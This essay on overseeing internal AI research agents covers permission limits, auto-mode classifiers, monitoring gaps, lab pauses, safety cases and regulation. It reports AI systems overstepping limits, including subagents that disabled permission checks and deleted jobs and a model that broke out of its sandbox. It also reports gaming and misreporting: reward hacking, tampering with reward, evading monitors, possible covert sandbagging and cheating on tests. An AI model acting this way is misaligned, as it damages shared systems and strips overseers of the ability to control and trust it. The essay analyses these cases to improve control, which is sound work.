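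- open a pull request without merging it

The training software can load the model's weights on the agent's behalf, so the agent never has to read or copy them itself.

These permissions would probably be enough for the first afternoon. After that, as runs crash and early results come in, the agent needs access that the engineer probably didn't foresee.

| Later need | Narrowest useful permission | Cost of refusing | Cost of making the agent ask |
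|---|---|---|---|
| Find out why runs crashed | Read system logs for its own runs | The agent guesses and may waste more runs | A few minutes by day, perhaps a night |
| Correct the shared configuration | Override the setting for its own runs | Crashed runs wait for the file's owners | The owners have to read and understand the change |
| Install a missing software package | Use an internal store of approved packages | The agent spends hours writing a substitute | Someone has to check the package |
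| Stop runs that are stuck | Cancel only the runs it started | Stuck runs use up the budget | Someone has to confirm who owns them |
| Check training data for test questions | Use a service that reports matches without showing the questions | The final score may mean nothing | Someone has to decide whether to trust the agent with the questions |
| Extend the final run | One increase in budget, up to a ceiling | The result is less conclusive | Someone has to judge whether the early results justify it |

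If an agent can override the setting for its own runs, it loses little by being refused access to the shared configuration file, and the refusal prevents it from turning off logging across the cluster. Access to the test questions is harder to decide. An honest agent needs it to check whether any questions have leaked into the training data, but a dishonest agent could use it to put them there. Allowing the agent to use only a matching service solves this, but only if somebody has already built one.

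The row on stuck runs resembles two real cases at Anthropic. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the first, in which an agent in a long session tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand containers and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of processors. The auto mode classifier stopped it. The second is the case of unmonitored agents that Anthropic disclosed in August. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, the agent launched subagents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out through the deletions. It believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

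If each agent had been able to cancel only its own jobs, others' jobs would have been safe in both cases without anyone having to judge the agent's motives. Similarly, the OpenAI model that tried to kill every process it had permission to stop could have stopped fewer processes if it had been given fewer permissions.

These limits don't prevent the fine-tuning agent from writing a filter that removes the examples of refusals, because filtering data is part of its job. But they confine the harm to a proposed recipe, which changes nothing outside the experiment until someone accepts it. The laboratory still has to judge the recipe, which may be difficult, but it doesn't have to judge all 2,000 actions in time to prevent damage.

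### What a refusal costs

An automatic refusal can delay an agent only slightly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier gives the agent the reason for a block, and the agent usually needs only one retry to find another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the run if there is no one to ask.

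On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, the two-day task would have about eight false stops, which is tolerable if each only requires a retry and they are spread out. The block rate Anthropic reported for August was much lower. But unlike random errors, blocks caused by a missing permission can come close together. An agent that cannot fix the configuration file may try several ways of achieving the same thing and reach three blocks in a few minutes. If that happens at eleven at night, the engineer may not discover until morning that the run has stopped.

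Requests to people cost more because of when they arrive. Suppose somebody is available for eight hours a day and answers within 15 minutes, and the agent is equally likely to ask at any time. A third of requests then wait a quarter of an hour, and the rest wait eight hours on average for the working day to begin:

(1/3 × 0.25) + (2/3 × 8) ≈ 5.4 hours.

Two requests that each halt all work would therefore take up nearly 11 of the 48 hours. The agent may be able to do something else while it waits, and a person on call overnight would cut the wait to minutes. But that person probably wouldn't know the project, and would have to decide whether the experiment needs the access.

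### Fixed, temporary and on-request permissions

An agent that does one thing can have a short, stable list of permissions. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* gives the examples of agents that respond to security incidents, sort support tickets or review code, each with an identity that carries only the access its function needs. A research agent, however, discovers what it needs by doing the work, and a surprising result can send it to data or software that had seemed irrelevant. Anthropic acknowledges that sandboxes need maintenance because every new capability has to be configured, and that anything requiring wider network access weakens the isolation.

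Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that a system with fixed permissions is relatively easy to design, but one in which programs can ask for changes to their permissions while they run is much more complicated. Someone must then check whether an agent can edit a file, whether it can change the rule about who can edit the file, and whether it can change who controls that rule.

Fixed permissions are the easiest to check and never interrupt a task that stays within them. But for open-ended research, they have to cover everything a project might need, so most agents will have access they never use. Permissions also tend to accumulate, because people notice missing ones but rarely unnecessary ones. An agent that inherits an engineer's account starts with all the access the engineer has gained over years. Anthropic hasn't settled whether agents should have their own identities or act as extensions of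 their users, and expects some mixture of the two.

Temporary permissions solve part of this by expiring when the task should end. Access that lasts two days instead of 30 is open to misuse for a fifteenth of the time. But research overruns. If the agent's password expires after 48 hours and the final run needs 50, the laboratory may lose the most expensive part of the task. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a similar choice when an owner withdraws access to a file in use. Letting the user finish may be unsafe, but cutting the user off may badly disrupt the work. Unless the laboratory suspects the agent of sabotage, a sensible compromise for training runs is to let a run already under way finish but stop the agent from starting anything new.

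Granting permissions on request keeps an agent's access as small as possible at any given time, but it weakens the main argument for affordance limits, which is that they don't require anyone to understand the agent's work. Whoever answers a request has to understand that work well enough to judge the agent's reason. If that person approves requests out of habit, the permission offers little protection. Each request does at least concern one specific resource, and it can go to the resource's owner instead of the engineer who wants the result.

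The two-day task probably needs all three. The initial list can be fixed for every project of this kind, the computing budget and data access can expire, and only unusual requests, such as access to the test questions, should need a person's approval. When several agents ask for the same thing, the laboratory can build a narrow version of it and add that to the fixed list. The number of requests should then fall for familiar work, though it will fall less for research that is really new.

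### When people loosen the limits

An engineer who has lost a night's work because of a missing permission has a good reason to grant too much access next time. Saltzer and Schroeder's eighth principle is that protection must be easy to use, so that people routinely apply it correctly.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, its coding tool, suggest how far users can loosen an agent's permissions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting the agent run certain shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) without asking. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run freely, which is almost as permissive because an agent can write a Python program to do nearly anything. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks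 or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

These users are Anthropic's customers, not its research staff. Many can choose their own settings and work on their own computers, where a mistake may ruin their project but won't affect other people's training runs on a shared cluster. Inside the company, auto mode is the default for all use of Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic employees as saying that almost everyone there uses it. Although the customer figures are good evidence of what people do with inconvenient limits they control, they are weak evidence of how many laboratory agents run without any limits.

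They also support the reply that the organisation, not each user, should control the limits. When a session enters auto mode, the tool ignores permission rules broad enough to let an agent run arbitrary programs, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Administrators can set the default for a whole organisation, as Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, did for all 550 of its employees.

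A user who can change modes with a keystroke can easily leave a safer default. Auto mode also relies on a classifier, which missed 17% of 52 real actions in which agents had overstepped in Anthropic's early tests. Anthropic describes it as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. A limit on the cluster or the network is harder to loosen because the engineer has no setting to change.

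A well-placed limit can even reduce how often an agent has to ask for permission. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that let it write freely within its workspace but denied it network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84%. A private copy of the repository would have the same effect for the fine-tuning agent, which could rewrite any file there without asking permission and without affecting anyone else.

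The deleted jobs show that limits can also loosen inside a laboratory without anyone deciding they should. The subagents skipped their permission checks because old instructions were still in use. Anthropic says that blocking controls now in place would very likely have prevented this. But the August report, in a passage thezvi quotes, acknowledges that offline monitoring still misses some employees and some use of clusters with very sensitive resources. Where that monitoring is missing, the limits on what an agent can reach may be the only check on it.

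## The case for better training or slower use where oversight falls short

Some people inside and outside the laboratories conclude from these gaps that control measures can't yet be the main safeguard. Some of them want to train models so well that they rarely attempt anything harmful, with monitoring as a second safeguard. Others want laboratories to use their models less, or build new ones more slowly, until oversight is adequate.

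For the fine-tuning task, people who favor better training would focus on making the agent unwilling to raise the coding score by cheating. Those who want to slow down might limit the agent to tasks of an hour or two, or keep the team on an older model until the laboratory can properly check two days of work.

### Alignment as the main safeguard

OpenAI took the training-first position when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and describes monitoring as an additional layer that also shows the company where alignment needs more work. OpenAI still monitors the full trajectories of Astra and similar models inside the company, and it evaluates a model's alignment before allowing internal use.

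Better training also reduces harm from actions that aren't monitored. In the earlier example with 80% coverage, 60 of 100 harmful attempts escaped. Training that halved the number of attempts would reduce this to 30 without stopping any honest work. To achieve the same result without better training, the monitor would have to detect 87.5% of the attempts it checked instead of half.

OpenAI's results also suggest that monitoring is getting harder. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to. If monitors become less reliable as models improve, it matters more whether the models attempt harm at all.

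### Repairing the training environments

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of what better training involves. Much of it concerns reinforcement learning (RL), the stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. Each task comes in an environment, which includes the software that scores the attempt. If the scoring is flawed, the model may learn to earn the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. An internal agent with this habit might edit the script that scores the engineer's recipe.

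In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. By spring, the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. It also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in some runs. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning, which would weaken monitoring.

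In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software to a common specification while the environments' owners tested and repaired them. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Some flawed environments still got through, sometimes because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

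To see how a model would behave without these protections, Anthropic trained one on 80 real environments with exploitable flaws. It then tested the model in simulations that drew on recent incidents and used another language model to generate the result of every action. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it repeatedly tried to get around monitoring in order to cheat on a task. In the cybersecurity simulations, the same model before this training behaved better, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

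The comparison with the same model before the extra training is the most convincing part, since the training was the main difference. It suggests that heavy exposure to reward hacking can make a model willing to carry out long sequences of harmful actions. It is much weaker evidence of what happens when a few flawed environments remain in a large, mostly sound collection, which is Anthropic's situation. The company suspects that such environments contributed to the July break-ins, but it doesn't believe that cheating in training was the only cause.

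### Whether the training worked

A laboratory that puts training first still has to test whether the training worked, and its tests and monitors depend on much the same ability to see what a model is doing. OpenAI's evidence shows the difficulty. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

Suppose that Sol took 200 seriously harmful actions in such a test and the monitor flagged 80% of them, producing 160 flags. Astra's 80 flags could then mean that it took 100 harmful actions and the monitor worked equally well, or that it took 200 and the monitor caught only 40%. OpenAI's finding that Astra is harder to monitor makes the second explanation more plausible than it would otherwise be, but doesn't establish that the monitor missed anything in this test.

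*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* argues that counts of flags on everyday tasks don't support any general conclusion about alignment, and that OpenAI should claim only that the model did better on the evaluations. Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already doing this on safety-related tasks. Covert sandbagging would be especially damaging in an internal agent, because laboratories use such agents for safety research.

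Sydney Von Arx, founder of the nonprofit Nightingale, told Axios that the lack of insight into models' reasoning was "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face". She was referring to a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that the company did not design it to do so.

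OpenAI replies that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In its other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The ability to hide is different from a tendency to hide, but it makes good test results weaker evidence about that tendency. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated also limits what the results show.

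A better reply is that some of the evidence doesn't require anyone to read a model's reasoning. An engineer can check whether a scoring script gives full marks to an empty answer before any model trains on it. Anthropic's experiment with the 80 environments also provides a positive control, because the company knew it had trained the model to cheat and the simulations exposed the results. Its tests can therefore detect at least one kind of misalignment, provided the model doesn't conceal it.

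Both companies are looking for evidence beyond written reasoning that would reveal a model concealing its aims. Anthropic is investigating the July incidents with interpretability methods, which inspect a model's internal state. OpenAI concluded from its own results that it needs ways to audit alignment that don't rely only on written reasoning. Without them, better training can make models misbehave less often, but a laboratory can't safely treat that as a reason to monitor less.

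### The case for slowing down

*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* argues that internal use can endanger outsiders even if a company never releases the model. It compares AI companies to laboratories that test pathogens, where a leak can do harm long before there is a product. For example, an agent that helps write the security code that contains it might weaken that code and escape. At a minimum, companies should log all internal use of their frontier models, analyse the logs and follow up on worrying patterns. Soon afterwards, they would probably also need real-time systems that can intervene in the most urgent cases. Unless a company specifically says otherwise, outsiders should assume that it can't see everything its models are doing.

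That assumption was correct for OpenAI until this summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. It now covers all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. In August, Anthropic extended its offline monitoring to most other internal agent use. A critic who still wants to slow internal use therefore has to argue that the existing monitoring is inadequate.

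Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued on 12 September that safety work in general was falling behind. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which showed him what a group of misaligned agents might do if it were more capable. He fears that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

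Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so, but he isn't calling for a halt. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cyberattacks. Today's models do show these problems, so he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

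The case for slower use depends on which uses slow down. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model from the public would avoid misuse by outsiders but do little about the risks from internal agents, because a model used only by the laboratory's own researchers can still corrupt experiments, damage shared systems and speed up development of the next generation.

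### What the laboratories paused

OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted or delayed work several times in 2026, not counting OpenAI's earlier pause of its long-running model. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers the September pause and 1 October restart. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* describes Anthropic's latest delay, which affected pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

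| Company and period | What stopped | What the company did or required before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April, for about a month | Changes to production RL environments | Rebuilt the software and reviewed every repaired environment |
| OpenAI, from July | Frontier-model runs in research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet | Examined each workload separately and added controls where needed |
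| Anthropic, summer, for several weeks | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Added a real-time classifier; some environments also needed a manual review |
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced 18 August | RL training of its latest models intended for deployment | Hardened its research environments and extended monitoring |
| OpenAI, still on hold on 18 August | Its largest planned RL run | Required smaller-scale training first, to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment |
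| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | RL training and internal running of its frontier models | Attacked its own defences, repaired the flaws and restricted internet access |
| Anthropic, November to January at the earliest | Pretraining of its next model | Has to be satisfied with its safety and security progress |

Most of these measures affected how the companies train and test models, and would not have prevented an engineer from giving an existing agent a two-day task. OpenAI's September pause also stopped internal use. The pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, about a month after OpenAI had announced that it was hardening its research environments. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences, and they found flaws the company hadn't known about.

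The September incident shows that a short pause may not be enough, since two weeks of work in August had left at least one way out. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the later repairs were enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disclosed several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

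On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining by at least six weeks to improve safety, and that this had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The delay wasn't a response to an incident. So many fixes suggest the time was useful, though it's unclear how many of the issues an agent could have exploited. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic also limited employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Of all Anthropic's measures, this limit comes closest to slowing internal use until oversight catches up.

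Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry. If a laboratory produced a much better model every 120 days and couldn't start work on the next one without it, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working in the meantime. A two-week wait is therefore unlikely to slow progress much, and is useful mainly as time to examine a new model before it influences its successor.

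Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei's proposed waiting period would exempt safety work. The exemption makes sense if the slowdown is meant to let safety research catch up. OpenAI similarly prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved paused workloads to more secure environments. But a misaligned model could be especially damaging in safety research, and the exemption would give the least-tested agents access to some of the most sensitive work. Close human review would therefore matter more for safety work than for ordinary engineering.

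### Safety cases before work continues

A laboratory that sets its own conditions for resuming can always decide that it has met them. Safety cases would at least require it to give its reasons. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that AI developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and that safety cases can also inform decisions about internal deployment. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue.

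A safety case for the fine-tuning agent might claim that no two-day task can cause lasting harm outside its own experiment. The laboratory would have to support this with more specific claims, each with its own evidence:

- The agent can't change shared files or merge its own code, and engineers have confirmed this by trying.
- The monitor reads every trajectory and catches a stated share of the faults that testers plant in them.
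- Someone other than the engineer examines each recipe before another team uses it.

Setting out the argument this way makes it easier to see which claim is weakest and what would refute it. If the agent managed to edit the cluster's configuration file, the first claim would be false and the laboratory would have to stop and revise the case. A case that relied mainly on alignment would need evidence that the laboratory's tests could expose a model hiding its aims. By OpenAI's own account, it probably couldn't show that its tests could expose covert sandbagging by Astra.

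Safety cases also put the burden of proof on the developer, who must stop work unless they can give evidence of safety. *Coordinated pausing*, an earlier paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that developers respond together whenever a model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities. Requiring a safety case is much stricter when tests are unreliable, because under the earlier scheme work continues until somebody finds evidence of danger.

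On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed common limits on how capable AI should become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). OpenAI suggested basing common benchmarks partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts what comes next in a text. It is fairly easy to calculate, but it reflects general ability and may not track how well a model can evade a monitor.

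Someone also has to judge the case, and an evaluator who can't see the evidence behind a claim can check only whether the argument is coherent. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants Amodei himself to make a much better case. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find out. He also doubts that the evaluators now working inside the laboratories have received the employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

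### Those who reject a slowdown

The US administration's main objection to a slowdown is that America would lose the AI race. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's reaction offered little hope of a joint slowdown. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly.

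Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in mid-September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to hold back a model. On this view, each developer can delay its own models when it finds a problem, without a common rule. But a careful developer may fall behind a careless one, and OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards.

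Amodei accepts part of the argument about competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. But he thinks the United States can slow down somewhat if it also restricts China's access to advanced chips.

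The fear of losing a race is a stronger argument against stopping all frontier training than against limiting particular internal uses. If a laboratory barred unattended agents from its most sensitive clusters for three months, its engineers would lose some time, but it could still train models and serve customers. A country's lead is unlikely to depend on whether one fine-tuning agent can work overnight. The argument against limiting internal uses is stronger if internal agents are doing much of the research, as they may soon be.

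Other critics distrust the industry's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but doubts that AI companies should regulate themselves. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. His argument is a reason for someone other than the companies to set the conditions for slowing down, though it doesn't settle whether slowing down is a good idea.

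### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act regulates internal use of AI models mainly by requiring disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that includes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of any such assessments, normally every three months. The Act doesn't specify how much agent activity a company has to monitor or give the state power to approve or block an internal deployment.

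OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company's practices fit the Californian law and the EU AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It applies OpenAI's risk process to models deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight. A fine-tuning agent that turned off the cluster's logging to avoid a monitor would raise that concern. An agent that deleted the refusal examples by mistake probably wouldn't, even though the resulting model could be just as dangerous.

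The Act requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, which gives companies a reason to promise little in it. Thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for the Californian law that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary policy that governs its safeguards. He worries that companies could likewise submit one risk assessment to satisfy the law and use another to make their real decisions.

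Amodei's proposed federal legislation would go much further. According to Diario TI, it would require frontier companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and it would let regulators block internal uses that posed an unacceptable risk. Some members of Congress consider even this too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

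## Whether a monitor can judge long research tasks

All three views depend to some extent on how well one model can judge another's research. Trusted monitoring works if a weaker model can follow what a stronger one has done. Untrusted monitoring removes the difference in ability, but the laboratory then needs some reason to think the monitor doesn't share the agent's faults. Resampling needs steps the laboratory can repeat without much time or compute, and then compare. Toy problems usually meet all of these conditions, but research projects meet them only for some kinds of work.

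### Code, experiments and choices

The fine-tuning agent's data filter is code, so the engineer can test it, for example by feeding it 100 examples it should keep and counting how many survive. The dozen short training runs have a clear metric, the coding score. But the agent also makes choices that no test or metric settles, such as which settings are worth trying, whether a crashed run reveals a problem with the recipe, and whether slightly longer answers count as "worse".

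Models are weakest at this last kind of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's latest tests of public models, including some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Scoring arguments is close to a monitor's job, though philosophy is very different from fine-tuning.

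These abilities are improving. METR rates the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year ago models were "clearly below the bar". Any conclusion about what monitors can't judge may therefore be out of date within a year or two, but the agents they monitor will have improved too.

### When a good score needs judging

Even when a program scores the work, somebody has to decide whether a high score is genuine. METR ran into this problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gives the model tasks that people have already done, fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s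 Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a time horizon isn't how long an agent runs. The fine-tuning agent runs for two days, but the same work might take the engineer two weeks by hand.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task doesn't allow. When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, its usual rule, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours. The interval for that estimate was wide, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider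 any of these figures a robust measurement.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, even though all the estimates are based on the same attempts by the model. This is partly because METR has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more, so a few disputed successes can greatly change the estimate. A laboratory judging one two-day project has even less evidence, and would have to decide whether a single high score was genuine.

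METR also had written rules to apply, whereas the engineer's two-sentence instructions don't specify whether the agent may train on new examples that closely resemble the test questions. Some engineers would call that cheating, and others sensible practice as long as no question appears word for word. METR believes the exact wording of a task's instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might reduce cheating as well as make it easier to judge.

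An agent can legitimately pass a test and still produce poor work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents did substantially worse in follow-up work that assessed their output as a whole rather than with an automatic scoring program. The commentator Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatic scoring steers benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks and away from messy, real work. He points to OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, where the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. People disagree about how to interpret that gap, but it is a good reason not to assume that a monitor will do as well on a laboratory's real tasks as it does on benchmark tasks.

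### Two rejected papers

The most detailed evidence on agents' open-ended research comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agent's paper on their question as they would any conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

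The first question was whether researchers can break down a language model's "persona", or stable pattern of behaviour, into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The second was how to build a detector that warns when a model that predicts from tables of data has become materially less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, additional computing credits and open access to the web. It could launch subagents and use three outside AI reviewing tools, and it had a reviewing subagent that saw only the finished paper.

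The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, and produced complete papers. People intervened to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving the persona paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre" and thought the agent had settled on its results after the fact. In the detector project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap".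 Both reviewers also found the papers very hard to read.

Most of the trouble came from decisions early in the projects, though each command could have looked fine on its own. Both agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but rejected the most ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The detector agent dropped all six of its approaches within fourteen hours and spent the remaining days on a paper about why they had failed.

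The sample was only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues say that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which may have influenced how they designed and interpreted the study. The researchers repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and most of the same failures appeared, so it is less likely that one model or one set of tools caused them.

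Even human experts disagree about research. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. A monitor can't be expected to match the correct verdict when experts don't agree on what it is.

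### What trusted monitoring needs

A weaker model can check a stronger one because checking is often easier than doing. How much easier it has to be depends on how far the monitor lags behind the agent. METR's original measurements had frontier models' time horizons doubling about every four months. At that rate, the time horizon of a monitor that is *m* months older than the agent is shorter by a factor of

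2^(*m*/4).

A monitor eight months older would have a quarter of the agent's time horizon. If the agent could do tasks of 16 hours, the monitor could do tasks of 4 hours, so it could check the agent's longest tasks only if checking were at least four times easier than doing them. The calculation is crude because METR measures how well models do tasks, not how well they check them. But it shows that choosing an older monitor for the sake of trust means using a much less capable one.

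Code with tests meets the condition easily. A weak monitor can run the data filter, sort the deleted examples by type and see that 3,000 of the 4,000 were refusals, without understanding how the filter chose them. Experiments with a clear metric are somewhat harder to judge. A weak monitor can rerun the scoring script on the finished model, compare the result with the two-page summary and check that the agent reported every run, but it may not recognise when the score is high for the wrong reason.

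Choices of question and interpretation often don't meet the condition, because checking them isn't much easier than doing the work. The reviewers of the two rejected papers had spent months on the same questions, and Kirgis and colleagues say that grading at this depth takes experts days. A model too weak to propose a good detector is probably also too weak to explain why six failed attempts don't prove that detectors are impossible.

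By July, Anthropic was using Claude Opus 4.6 for part of the first reading when monitoring work by more capable models. In February it had described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours, and reliable only at a much smaller set of simpler tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts Opus 4.6 at roughly 11 hours on METR's scale, while Claude Mythos Preview, which came before the strongest of the monitored models, had reached at least 16. That gap isn't large for checking code, but Opus 4.6 may be unable to tell whether an hour of unfamiliar research makes sense.

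An honest agent's research can look suspicious. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in the logs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers more convincing, yet an expert called one agent's methods bizarre. OpenAI warns that research a model has deliberately corrupted "may look like ordinary work", in a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

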